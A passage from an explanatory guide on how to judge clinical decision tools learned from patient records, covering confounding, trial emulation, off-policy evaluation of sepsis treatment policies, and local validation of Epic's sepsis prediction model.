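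Some of the 17-point gain for hypertension could be luck, because picking the option with the best past results favors options that did well by chance. If every option truly controlled hypertension in 48% of patients, and each patient had ten options with 50 past cases each, the best option would appear to control it in about 59%. Luck alone would then produce 11 of the 17 points. With 500 cases per option, it would produce only about 3. The cohort in the developers' illustration had about 15,000 decision points, so luck probably explains little of the gain for common kinds of patient and more of it for rare ones.

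Confounding is harder to quantify. Doctors may hesitate to add a drug when they suspect that a patient isn't taking the ones already prescribed. Such patients tend to do badly, and they would fall into the "no change" group, making an added drug look more effective than it is. The tool's developers mention that the records lacked data on adherence to treatment. The missing dosages may have the opposite effect, because the "no change" group includes patients whose doctors raised the dose, which may make that group's outcomes look better.

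Some of the gain is probably real, because blood pressure drugs work and doctors had left them unchanged at most of these visits. But that suggests a much simpler policy of adding the usual next drug whenever blood pressure is too high. The 65.1% estimate doesn't show how much the tool's personalised choice would add to this, and it assumes that every patient would have accepted the new drug. It is probably too optimistic, and a hospital shouldn't use it as a forecast. A more informative estimate would choose and measure the winners on separate records and compare them with the simple policy.

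### How the Stanford service checked its own answers

Researchers can test their methods on questions whose answers they already know. Stanford Medicine did this for a service that answered doctors' questions from 2017 to 2019 using the records of past patients. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes how the service worked. A doctor emailed a question, and a physician with training in medical data helped specify the patients, treatment, comparison, outcome and time period. A data specialist found suitable patients in Stanford's records or in one of two insurance databases. A data scientist ran the analysis, and the team went through the report with the doctor in person. The team completed 83 of the first 100 requests, and 35 of these compared treatments.

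To check the comparisons, the team ran its usual analysis on pairs of drugs and outcomes that earlier projects had classed as unrelated. A test with a 5% significance threshold should find a false link in about 5% of such pairs. The team found false links in 27 of 137 pairs from one collection (20%) and in 7 of 42 from another (17%). In *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, a 2019 talk about the same service, Shah put the range at 13 to 22% and called these results "false discoveries".

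About 20% of the comparisons with no real effect showed one. The share of the service's reported effects that are false is a different figure, and it depends on how many of the doctors' questions concern real effects. Suppose the service finds 80% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect in 20% of the other cases. If 50 of 100 questions concern a real effect, it will report 40 real effects and 10 false ones, so 20% of its positive findings are wrong. If only 20 do, it will report 16 of each, so half are wrong. Doctors should therefore trust a positive answer less when they ask about an unlikely effect.

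The team also repeated its analyses in different databases, and counted two databases as agreeing if both showed a significant effect in the same direction or neither showed a significant effect. Stanford's records agreed with one insurance database on 40 of 59 outcomes (68%) and with the other on 39 of 53 (74%). Callahan and colleagues note that randomised trials agree with each other at a similar rate, 67 to 87%. But agreement between databases is weaker evidence than agreement between trials, because an unrecorded confounder can bias the results from both databases in the same way. Shah also reported that different methods of matching patients agreed 79% of the time, so about one result in five depended on which method the analyst chose.

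The service had specialists to frame each question and explain each answer. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argued that this was necessary, unlike self-service tools, which hide how they process the data and leave the doctor to interpret the result. There is no obvious reason why a tool that a doctor opens between patients would make fewer errors than this team did. The project ended in August 2019, and ten of its consultations had directly informed patient care, according to Stanford. The team has since launched a company, Atropos Health, to offer this kind of service nationally.

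### Comparing records with randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups differ only by luck, even in ways that nobody recorded. Trials therefore provide a better benchmark than a second database. The most careful way to make the comparison is target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the trial they would like to run and then follow its protocol as closely as they can using existing records. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), used these steps:

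1. Extract the trial's design: who was eligible, which treatments it compared, the outcome, and the length of follow-up.
2. Find an equivalent for each item in the records.
3. Check that there are enough patients and that matching balances the known confounders, without yet comparing outcomes between treatments.
4. Decide on all analyses in advance, including some on outcomes for which the right answer is known.
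5. Register the protocol publicly.
6. Run the analyses exactly as planned.
7. Compare the result with the trial's.

Writing down a trial also forces researchers to say when follow-up starts. Suppose 100 patients fall ill and 10 die within a month, before any of them has been given a certain drug. Of the 90 survivors, 45 then start the drug and 45 don't. The drug is useless, and 9 in each group die later. An analyst who compares patients who ever took the drug with those who never did will find that 9 of 45 users died (20%), compared with 19 of 55 non-users (35%). The drug looks helpful only because patients had to survive a month to take it. Researchers call this error immortal time bias. In a trial, follow-up starts when patients are assigned a treatment, so the 10 early deaths wouldn't count against either group. The error is easy to make with an adviser that labels past cases by the action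 people eventually took.

Wang and Schneeweiss report the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that applied this procedure to 32 drug trials. A few of these trials show what matching can and can't do. Each figure below is the rate of bad outcomes on the tested treatment divided by the rate on the alternative, so a figure under 1 favours the tested treatment.

| Trial | Condition | Randomised trial | Records before matching | Records after matching |
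|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Type 2 diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| EMPA-REG | Type 2 diabetes | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In the LEADER comparison, the drug appeared to cut bad outcomes by 43% in the unmatched records. Matching reduced this to 18%, close to the trial's 13%. For IMPACT, the treatment still appeared harmful after matching, although the trial found a benefit. Someone who saw only the matched figures could not tell which of the two matched results to believe.

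Across all the trials, the correlation between the results from the records and those from the trials was 0.82. The two agreed on statistical significance in 75% of cases, and the estimate from the records fell within the trial's margin of error in 66%. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers had chosen trials that seemed possible to copy with insurance data. Agreement on significance was 94% in the 16 trials that they managed to copy closely, but only 56% in the other 16. They made this division after the fact, so the size of the difference is somewhat uncertain.

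Heyard and colleagues, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, reanalysed the project's data and traced much of the disagreement to a few features of the trials: some treatments began in hospital, which insurance claims don't show; some drugs took a long time to work; and some trials made patients stop an existing treatment when they joined. In ordinary practice, few doctors stop one medicine on the day they start another for the sake of a clean comparison, so a trial that requires this may measure a different effect from the one seen in a database.

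The largest review so far, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging than RCT-DUPLICATE. It collected 106 comparisons of an emulation with its trial and found a correlation of 0.58. The two results were statistically compatible in 79% of cases, and in 87% when the emulation closely copied the trial. This is a lenient standard, because two very imprecise results are almost always compatible. Only 50% passed the stricter test of whether both results were on the same side of "no effect", allowing for their margins of error. Cancer trials seem especially difficult to emulate. *Target trial emulation in oncology* (2026) reports that only 9 of 21 emulations passed both the significance test and the test of whether the estimate fell within the trial's margin of error.

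All the emulations in that review also came after the trial's results were public, so the researchers could have known which result to expect, but an adviser has to answer before there is a trial. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hemkens and colleagues, which included only studies of routine health data published before the corresponding trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment. However, the earlier review covered only 16 comparisons, and its studies were not designed as emulations, so it may overstate the problem for careful work.

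A few researchers have started to predict trial results in advance. Wang and Schneeweiss did so for two of their 32 trials, and in both the estimate from the records was similar to the trial's, although one trial was too small to be a demanding test. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* (2025) checked its method against one finished trial and then against a second when the results came out. A supplier that claims its adviser can identify what works best could do the same by choosing several trials in the user's field, publishing what the adviser would have concluded from past cases, and reporting every disagreement with the trial results.

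### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

Evaluation is harder still for a learned decision policy, which recommends a series of actions for the same patient. The records describe what happened under the doctors' policy, but the developers want to know what would have happened under the learned one. Estimating this from the records is called off-policy evaluation.

The usual method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy would have done. Gottesman and colleagues give the formula:

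$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of patients and $R_n$ is the score for patient $n$'s outcome, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death. The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action $a_t$ in the patient's state $s_t$, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. The importance weight $w_n$ is the product of these fractions over all of patient $n$'s decisions.

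Most learned policies recommend only one action in each state. If a doctor departs from the recommendation even once, the top of one fraction becomes zero and the patient drops out of the calculation. Suppose the policy agrees with doctors half the time and each patient has ten decisions. Doctors would agree with the policy on all ten decisions for $(1/2)^{10}$ of patients, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 histories out of 10,000 remain usable. If one of those ten patients had died instead of surviving, the estimated survival rate would fall by about 10 points.

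The usable histories may also carry very unequal weights. To allow for this, researchers compute the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If ten patient histories have equal weights, the effective sample size is 10. If nine have a weight of 10 and one has a weight of 1,000, it is about 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

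*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) tested learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke. It reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and cites 10% as a common minimum for reliable estimates. The largest weight was about a million billion.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known learned policy in medicine is the Artificial Intelligence Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It learned from intensive care records of patients with sepsis to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. The developers estimated that its policy was better than the doctors'. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it would have recommended.

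Confounding could explain the mortality finding. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients. If a policy mostly recommends moderate doses, the patients whose doses differed most from its recommendations will include many of the sickest. More of these patients will die, even if the dose makes no difference.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included Komorowski, trained policies on similar records of 19,275 patients and found that the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained plenty of evidence that aggressive treatment went badly and almost none about minimal treatment. The algorithm therefore estimated that minimal treatment might be better. This is much like the asthma error, but here the output is an instruction to withhold treatment.

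The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices. To simplify the data, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups, using a method that starts from random positions. When they repeated this with different starting positions and changed nothing else, the new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. A user who sees one recommended dose can't tell that another run of the same software might have recommended a different one.

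The estimates of the policies' performance were no more stable. In the scoring that Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors' policy scored about 30, and a score of about 50 would mean that no patient died. One method gave the learned policy a score of 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time. More cautious methods gave plausible scores, but couldn't clearly distinguish the learned policy from one that chose treatments at random or one that never treated anyone.

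*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how a policy of never treating critically ill patients can get a high score in off-policy evaluation. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from such patients, so the weights of those who died are close to zero, and most of the deaths drop out of the calculation. The researchers decided not to use this kind of evaluation. Anyone considering a learned policy can therefore ask the supplier to score "never act" and "act at random" with the method used for the recommended policy. If either gets a similar score, the recommended policy's score is not evidence that it works.

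Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician directly. In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), its developers denied that their evaluation favoured the least sick patients, but acknowledged that their estimate might be biased. They also argued that where the policy and the doctors differ, little can be inferred about either, whichever was right. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't help a hospital much, because the hospital wants the policy for precisely those cases, and the records provide the least evidence about them.

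### Newer policies, same evaluation

Later systems have more elaborate designs, but their developers still judge them mainly from old records. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) reported that a second version, AI Clinician II, scored higher than both the doctors and the original on three off-policy methods. To keep the calculation stable, the researchers capped each patient's weight at 10 billion, so one patient could still outweigh all the others. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examined the four-hour interval between decisions. Shorter intervals would let a policy react faster, but they would also add decisions on which the doctor and the policy could differ, leaving fewer usable patient histories.

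The most recent policies use large language models. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes one for intensive care, which its developers evaluated off-policy because they couldn't try it on patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) is more open than most papers about how difficult off-policy evaluation is. Even a simpler policy that the researchers fitted to the doctors' actions had an effective sample size of only 2.46 out of 500 patients. They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which the effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531.

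These researchers point out that their main estimate doesn't depend on the weights in the same way. It uses fitted Q evaluation, which learns a model of how good each action is from all the records and then applies the model to the new policy. This uses far more patients, so a tiny effective sample size doesn't make the estimate useless. But where doctors rarely took the recommended action, the model has to extrapolate from cases that differ from the one in question. Unrecorded severity also biases its estimates, just as it biases a simple comparison of two treatments. The impossible score of 70 that Gottesman and colleagues obtained also came from a model.

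Asking a narrower question can make past outcomes easier to compare. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou and colleagues, JAMA, 2025) examined only when to add vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, for patients already on a first. The study's learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, compared with the 31% who received it, and patients whose doctors had acted in line with the rule were less likely to die. Focusing on one drug leaves fewer ways for a doctor and the rule to disagree, and doctors vary a good deal in when they start vasopressin, so there are more cases to compare. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but doctors may still have withheld the drug for reasons they didn't record. A hospital that adopted the rule would give vasopressin to many patients whose doctors would now choose not to use it. A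 randomised trial could show whether those patients benefit.

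## Testing the adviser's predictions on one's own cases

A prediction is easier to check than a recommendation, because the predicted outcome eventually happens or doesn't. An organisation that is considering an adviser can therefore run it on its own cases and count how often it is right, in five steps:

1. Fix the decision that the adviser will inform and the level of risk at which users will act.
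2. Run the adviser on past local cases.
3. Run a silent trial, in which the adviser scores live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output.
4. Compare the results with what staff already achieve without the adviser.
5. Reject the adviser if it falls short of a standard that the organisation wrote down before step 2.

Hospitals often skip this testing entirely. The best-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each hospitalized adult's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, updates the score several times an hour, and alerts staff when it passes a cut-off chosen by the hospital. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model when an outside team published a test of it in 2021.

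### Deciding what an alert is for

A score has no effect until someone acts on it, so the test should start with the action. Suppose a lender loses \$9,000 when a borrower defaults and earns \$1,000 when one repays. If an applicant's risk of default is $p$, turning them down saves \$9,000 with probability $p$ and forgoes \$1,000 with probability $1-p$. Rejection pays when $9{,}000p > 1{,}000(1-p)$, which means when $p$ is above 10%. More generally, if acting on a true case brings a benefit $B$ and acting needlessly costs $C$, the threshold is

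$$p_t = \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Hospitals have no standard figure for the harm of missing a case of sepsis, but a doctor can say how many patients she would examine to find one. Her threshold is a 10% risk if she would examine ten, and 20% if she would examine only five, perhaps because each examination leads to a course of antibiotics.

### What the Michigan test found

The 2021 test covered roughly 38,500 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The researchers used a definition of sepsis close to the federal government's and counted only the scores the model gave before a patient met that definition.

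They first measured discrimination, which is how well the scores separate patients who will have the outcome from those who won't. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

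In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, explains the tool's lower accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised it.

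Michigan used a cut-off score of 6, within the range that Epic suggested. At that cut-off, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). It raised alerts on 18% of all patients but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

These percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. Among 10,000 patients, of whom 7% develop sepsis, they give:

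| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 231 | 469 | 700 |
| No sepsis | 1,581 | 7,719 | 9,300 |

Only 231 of the 1,812 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of about 13%. The study reported 12%. If staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have to examine about eight patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 for the same policy, but eight is the number that fits 12%.) If they examined the patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 examinations to find one case.

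Epic disputed the conclusions. It told reporters that Michigan had set a low cut-off, which would produce more false alarms, and that a smaller study in South Carolina had linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. Epic is right about the cut-off, but the model missed two thirds of the cases even at that low setting and would have missed more at a higher one.

### Weighing catches against false alarms

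Whether 231 catches are worth 1,581 false alarms depends on the threshold. Net benefit puts both on one scale:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true alerts, $FP$ the number of false ones and $N$ the number of patients. The last fraction is the weight of a false alarm relative to a true case found. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, because a doctor who would examine ten patients to find one case accepts nine false alarms for each case found. At 20% it is 1/4.

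$$\text{At 10\%:}\quad 0.0231 - 0.1581 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \approx +0.0055$$

$$\text{At 20\%:}\quad 0.0231 - 0.1581 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \approx -0.016$$

With a 10% threshold, the model is worth as much as finding 55 cases per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. With a 20% threshold, the same model does more harm than good on the same patients. A hospital might therefore gain from the model if an alert means that a nurse takes a second look, but lose if an alert starts antibiotics. Net benefit is positive only when the share of alerts that are right exceeds the threshold, so it turns negative once the threshold passes about 13%.

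The alerts also stop being the best policy when the threshold is too low. At a 5% threshold, the model's net benefit is about 0.015, compared with 0.021 for examining every patient. At Michigan's accuracy, the alerts are the best policy only for a hospital with a threshold between about 6% and 13%. A supplier that claims its adviser is useful should be able to state the thresholds for which this is true.

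### Reading a calibration plot

If users see a percentage and not just an alert, the adviser must also be well calibrated. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the adviser ranks patients. If a developer halved every predicted risk, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a 20% risk would appear to have a 10% risk.

Suppose a local test gives these points for a calibration plot, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis:

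| Average predicted risk | 2% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the outcome | 2% | 8% | 12% | 20% |

The points start on the diagonal and fall further below it as the predicted risk rises, so the adviser exaggerates high risks. Points above the diagonal would mean that it understates risk. The points near the user's threshold for acting matter most. Here a doctor with a threshold of 15% would act on patients with a predicted risk of 20%, although only 12% of them have the outcome. It also helps to check how many cases each point represents, since the highest-risk groups are often tiny.

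Some scores look like percentages but aren't. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model, in which a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. When the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and treated them as risks, predicted and observed frequencies differed by about 5 percentage points on average. That is a large gap for hospitals where only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

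### When the adviser copies the doctor

An adviser can also score well in a test by repeating what staff already know. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, and an hour later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. If the order is one of the model's inputs, it raises the patient's risk score straight away. The model then appears to have given an hour's warning, but the doctor had already acted. Researchers call this leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the doctor's decision.

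The first version of Epic's model did use antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the earliest sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, that order came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then evaluated the model under three different rules for which predictions counted.

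| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors suspected anything, the model was no better than chance, so it couldn't give a hospital useful early warnings. Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because less is also known about a patient early on. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Leakage may therefore account for less than half of the drop in Epic's model.

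In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different ways of working and published positive effects on patients. Such effects are possible, since an alert could remind a busy team to finish what one doctor had started, but a hospital couldn't infer them from an AUROC of 0.87.

A user can repeat this check on any adviser. The user lists when each input enters the record, notes the time of the first human action that shows suspicion, and counts only the predictions made before that action. In lending, for example, a model that predicts default may use the number of calls from the collections department, which phones only borrowers it already considers at risk.

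The recorded time of an outcome may be too late to use for judging whether a warning was early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition most often used to train these models. All eight patients had sepsis, so clinicians may be slower on a ward where most patients don't. Even so, a warning three hours before the official onset might come after a doctor at the bedside would have started treatment.

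### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems. All four already used the old version, so the researchers kept that running in the background for comparison. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. When each site's cut-off was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14% of the old version's.

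The new version also seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. The developer also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition in that first hour without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand, and the study left them out.

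A single average would also hide differences among the four sites. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and nothing on the screen would have indicated a problem.

### Running a silent trial

A test on past cases can miss problems that appear only in live use. A laboratory result may be recorded under the time the blood was drawn, even though it reached the record two hours later. A test on old records then gives the adviser information it wouldn't have had at the time. The live feed may also lack an input that the old records contain. A silent trial exposes such problems without putting patients at risk.

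The study by Dutta and colleagues is a good example to follow. It took place at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston that had not yet decided whether to use the new version of Epic's model. The team matched each of its inputs to a local database field and retrained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the software scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes and stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them. The team also read 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their database queries identified sepsis correctly.

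Across 198,494 encounters, the model's AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. At a cut-off of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, typically 3.4 hours before onset, but it flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of those flagged had sepsis. At every cut-off, at most half of the alerts were correct. The model had a positive net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm.

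The check for leakage gave a less clear result. Leaving out predictions made after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures didn't lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but leaving out those made after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance before clinical recognition did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 0.75. Some of that drop may be due to a change in which patients were counted, because another measure of accuracy improved at the same time.

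Hiding the scores matters because a visible alert can cause a patient to be recorded as having sepsis. When researchers apply the Sepsis-3 definition to records, they require a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient with a harmless fever and some other organ problem may count as a correctly predicted case. The hospitals in the study by Wong and colleagues were already relying on alerts, so a silent test wasn't feasible. The researchers instead checked that the recorded rate of sepsis hadn't changed after the switch, which makes the problem less likely but doesn't exclude it. Neither design can find sepsis that nobody treated, because the selective labels problem applies here too and untreated patients never meet the definition.

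A silent trial also shows how many alerts staff would receive, provided the analyst counts alerts as well as patients. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) silently ran the new version of a sepsis prediction model in a three-hospital system in Massachusetts, without retraining it. The usual method, which uses each patient's highest score, gave an AUROC of 0.86, with 14.5% of alerts right. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62 and only 4% of alerts were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

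Part of the gap comes from how the usual method picks scores. For a patient who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm two days earlier didn't count. For everyone else, they took the highest score from the whole stay. An analyst can select scores this way only after learning who developed sepsis, but a nurse has to respond to each alert as it comes.

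Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours so that staff are interrupted less. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had suppressed later, correct alerts. An organisation that plans to silence alerts should therefore test the adviser with the silencing switched on.

There is little systematic evidence on how well silent trials predict what happens after adoption. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of silent evaluations, outside tests and later monitoring, maps the studies without pooling their results because their methods and terms varied too much. So there is no reliable figure for how often a silent trial stops a bad adviser. A silent trial also can't show what users will do with the advice, which requires an experiment with users.

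### Comparing with present practice

An alert is useful only if it leads someone to do something they wouldn't have done anyway. In the 2021 Michigan study, the first version flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, but in 660 of those, doctors gave antibiotics no later than three hours after onset. That leaves 183 cases, 7% of all the sepsis cases, in which an alert might have prevented a delay. The first version raised alerts on about 6,900 stays, so staff would have had to respond to roughly 38 patients for each such case.

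The doctors were better than the model at finding sepsis. They treated in time about 60% of the 1,709 cases it missed and 660 of the cases it flagged. In total, they treated about two thirds of all cases in time, twice as many as the model flagged.

This changes the net benefit. If only 183 in 843 catches are new, the 231 catches per 10,000 patients shrink to about 50. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit falls from +0.0055 to

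$$0.0050 - 0.1581 \times \tfrac{1}{9} \approx -0.013$$

Counting only the cases that staff would have treated late may somewhat understate the model's benefit, since an alert could still have led to earlier antibiotics in cases already treated on time. But this count is closer to what the hospital gains than a count of every case the model flags, and the choice between them determines whether the result is positive or negative.

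Evidence on patients' outcomes would be more direct. In a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues, who cite the study, consider it prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases. Adding mild cases lowers the death rate even if treatment does not improve.

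### How many cases a test needs

The precision of a test depends mainly on the number of cases with the outcome, not on the total number of patients. Suppose an adviser's true sensitivity is 60%, meaning that it catches 60% of cases. The table shows the 95% margin of error for a local test's estimate of sensitivity, and how many patients the test would need.

| Cases with the outcome | Margin of error | Patients needed if 7% have the outcome | Patients needed if 1% do |
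|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±19 points | 360 | 2,500 |
| 50 | ±14 points | 710 | 5,000 |
| 100 | ±10 points | 1,430 | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 5,710 | 40,000 |

Statisticians often suggest at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without, which is a bare minimum for testing calibration. If an adviser predicts that 100 cases will have the outcome and 100 do, chance alone could have produced anything from about 80 to 120, so the test can't detect an adviser that overstates risk by a tenth. Dividing the 100 cases among the ten points of a calibration plot also leaves very few in most groups. Dutta and colleagues calculated their minimum in advance using a method published by Riley and colleagues, and an organisation with a statistician can do the same.

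Subgroups need their own check because good overall results can hide poor results in some groups. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the new version had an overall sensitivity of 62% and specificity of 88%. Among patients over 69, specificity was only 68%, so about a third of those without sepsis would have triggered an alert. Among adults under 34, specificity was 99% but sensitivity was only 35%. That sensitivity estimate is based on 54 cases and could be off by 13 points either way, but even 13 points higher it would be well below the overall 62%.

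Easy cases can also inflate the overall figure. Most of the encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied were emergency visits by people who went home the same day and very rarely had sepsis, so the model could fairly easily rank them below seriously ill patients. The AUROC was 0.89 for everyone but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that plans to use the alerts on its wards should look at the lower figure. Similarly, a lender that expects many first-time or self-employed borrowers should check the predictions for each group separately.

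### Writing down in advance what would stop adoption

By the time a test ends, the organisation has often paid for the software and someone has promised results, so it is tempting to pick the most flattering of the several measures usually available. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was highest, at 0.94, for the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, but the share of alerts that were correct was highest for Sepsis-3.

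A hospital willing to examine ten patients to find one case might write down these rules before it sees any results:

- Reject the adviser if fewer than 10% of its alerts are right, counting only each patient's first alert, and only if it comes before any order that shows suspicion of sepsis.
- Reject it if it finds fewer than a set number of cases that staff would have treated late.
- Reject it for any age group in which it catches less than half of the cases.
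- Reject it if a nurse would receive more than a set number of alerts per shift.
- If the margin of error is too wide to tell whether the adviser meets a rule, extend the silent trial.

The first rule needs to specify which predictions count. If it required only that "10% of alerts" be correct, the supplier and a sceptical doctor could both claim to be right. In the figures from Kamran and colleagues, 16% of the old version's alerts were correct when every prediction counted, which would pass, but only 5% were correct counting only predictions made before doctors showed any suspicion, which would fail.

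### Why one test is not enough

A good result at one site is weak evidence that a tool will work at another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools at 34 sites. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, and that it also advises customers to validate the tools locally.

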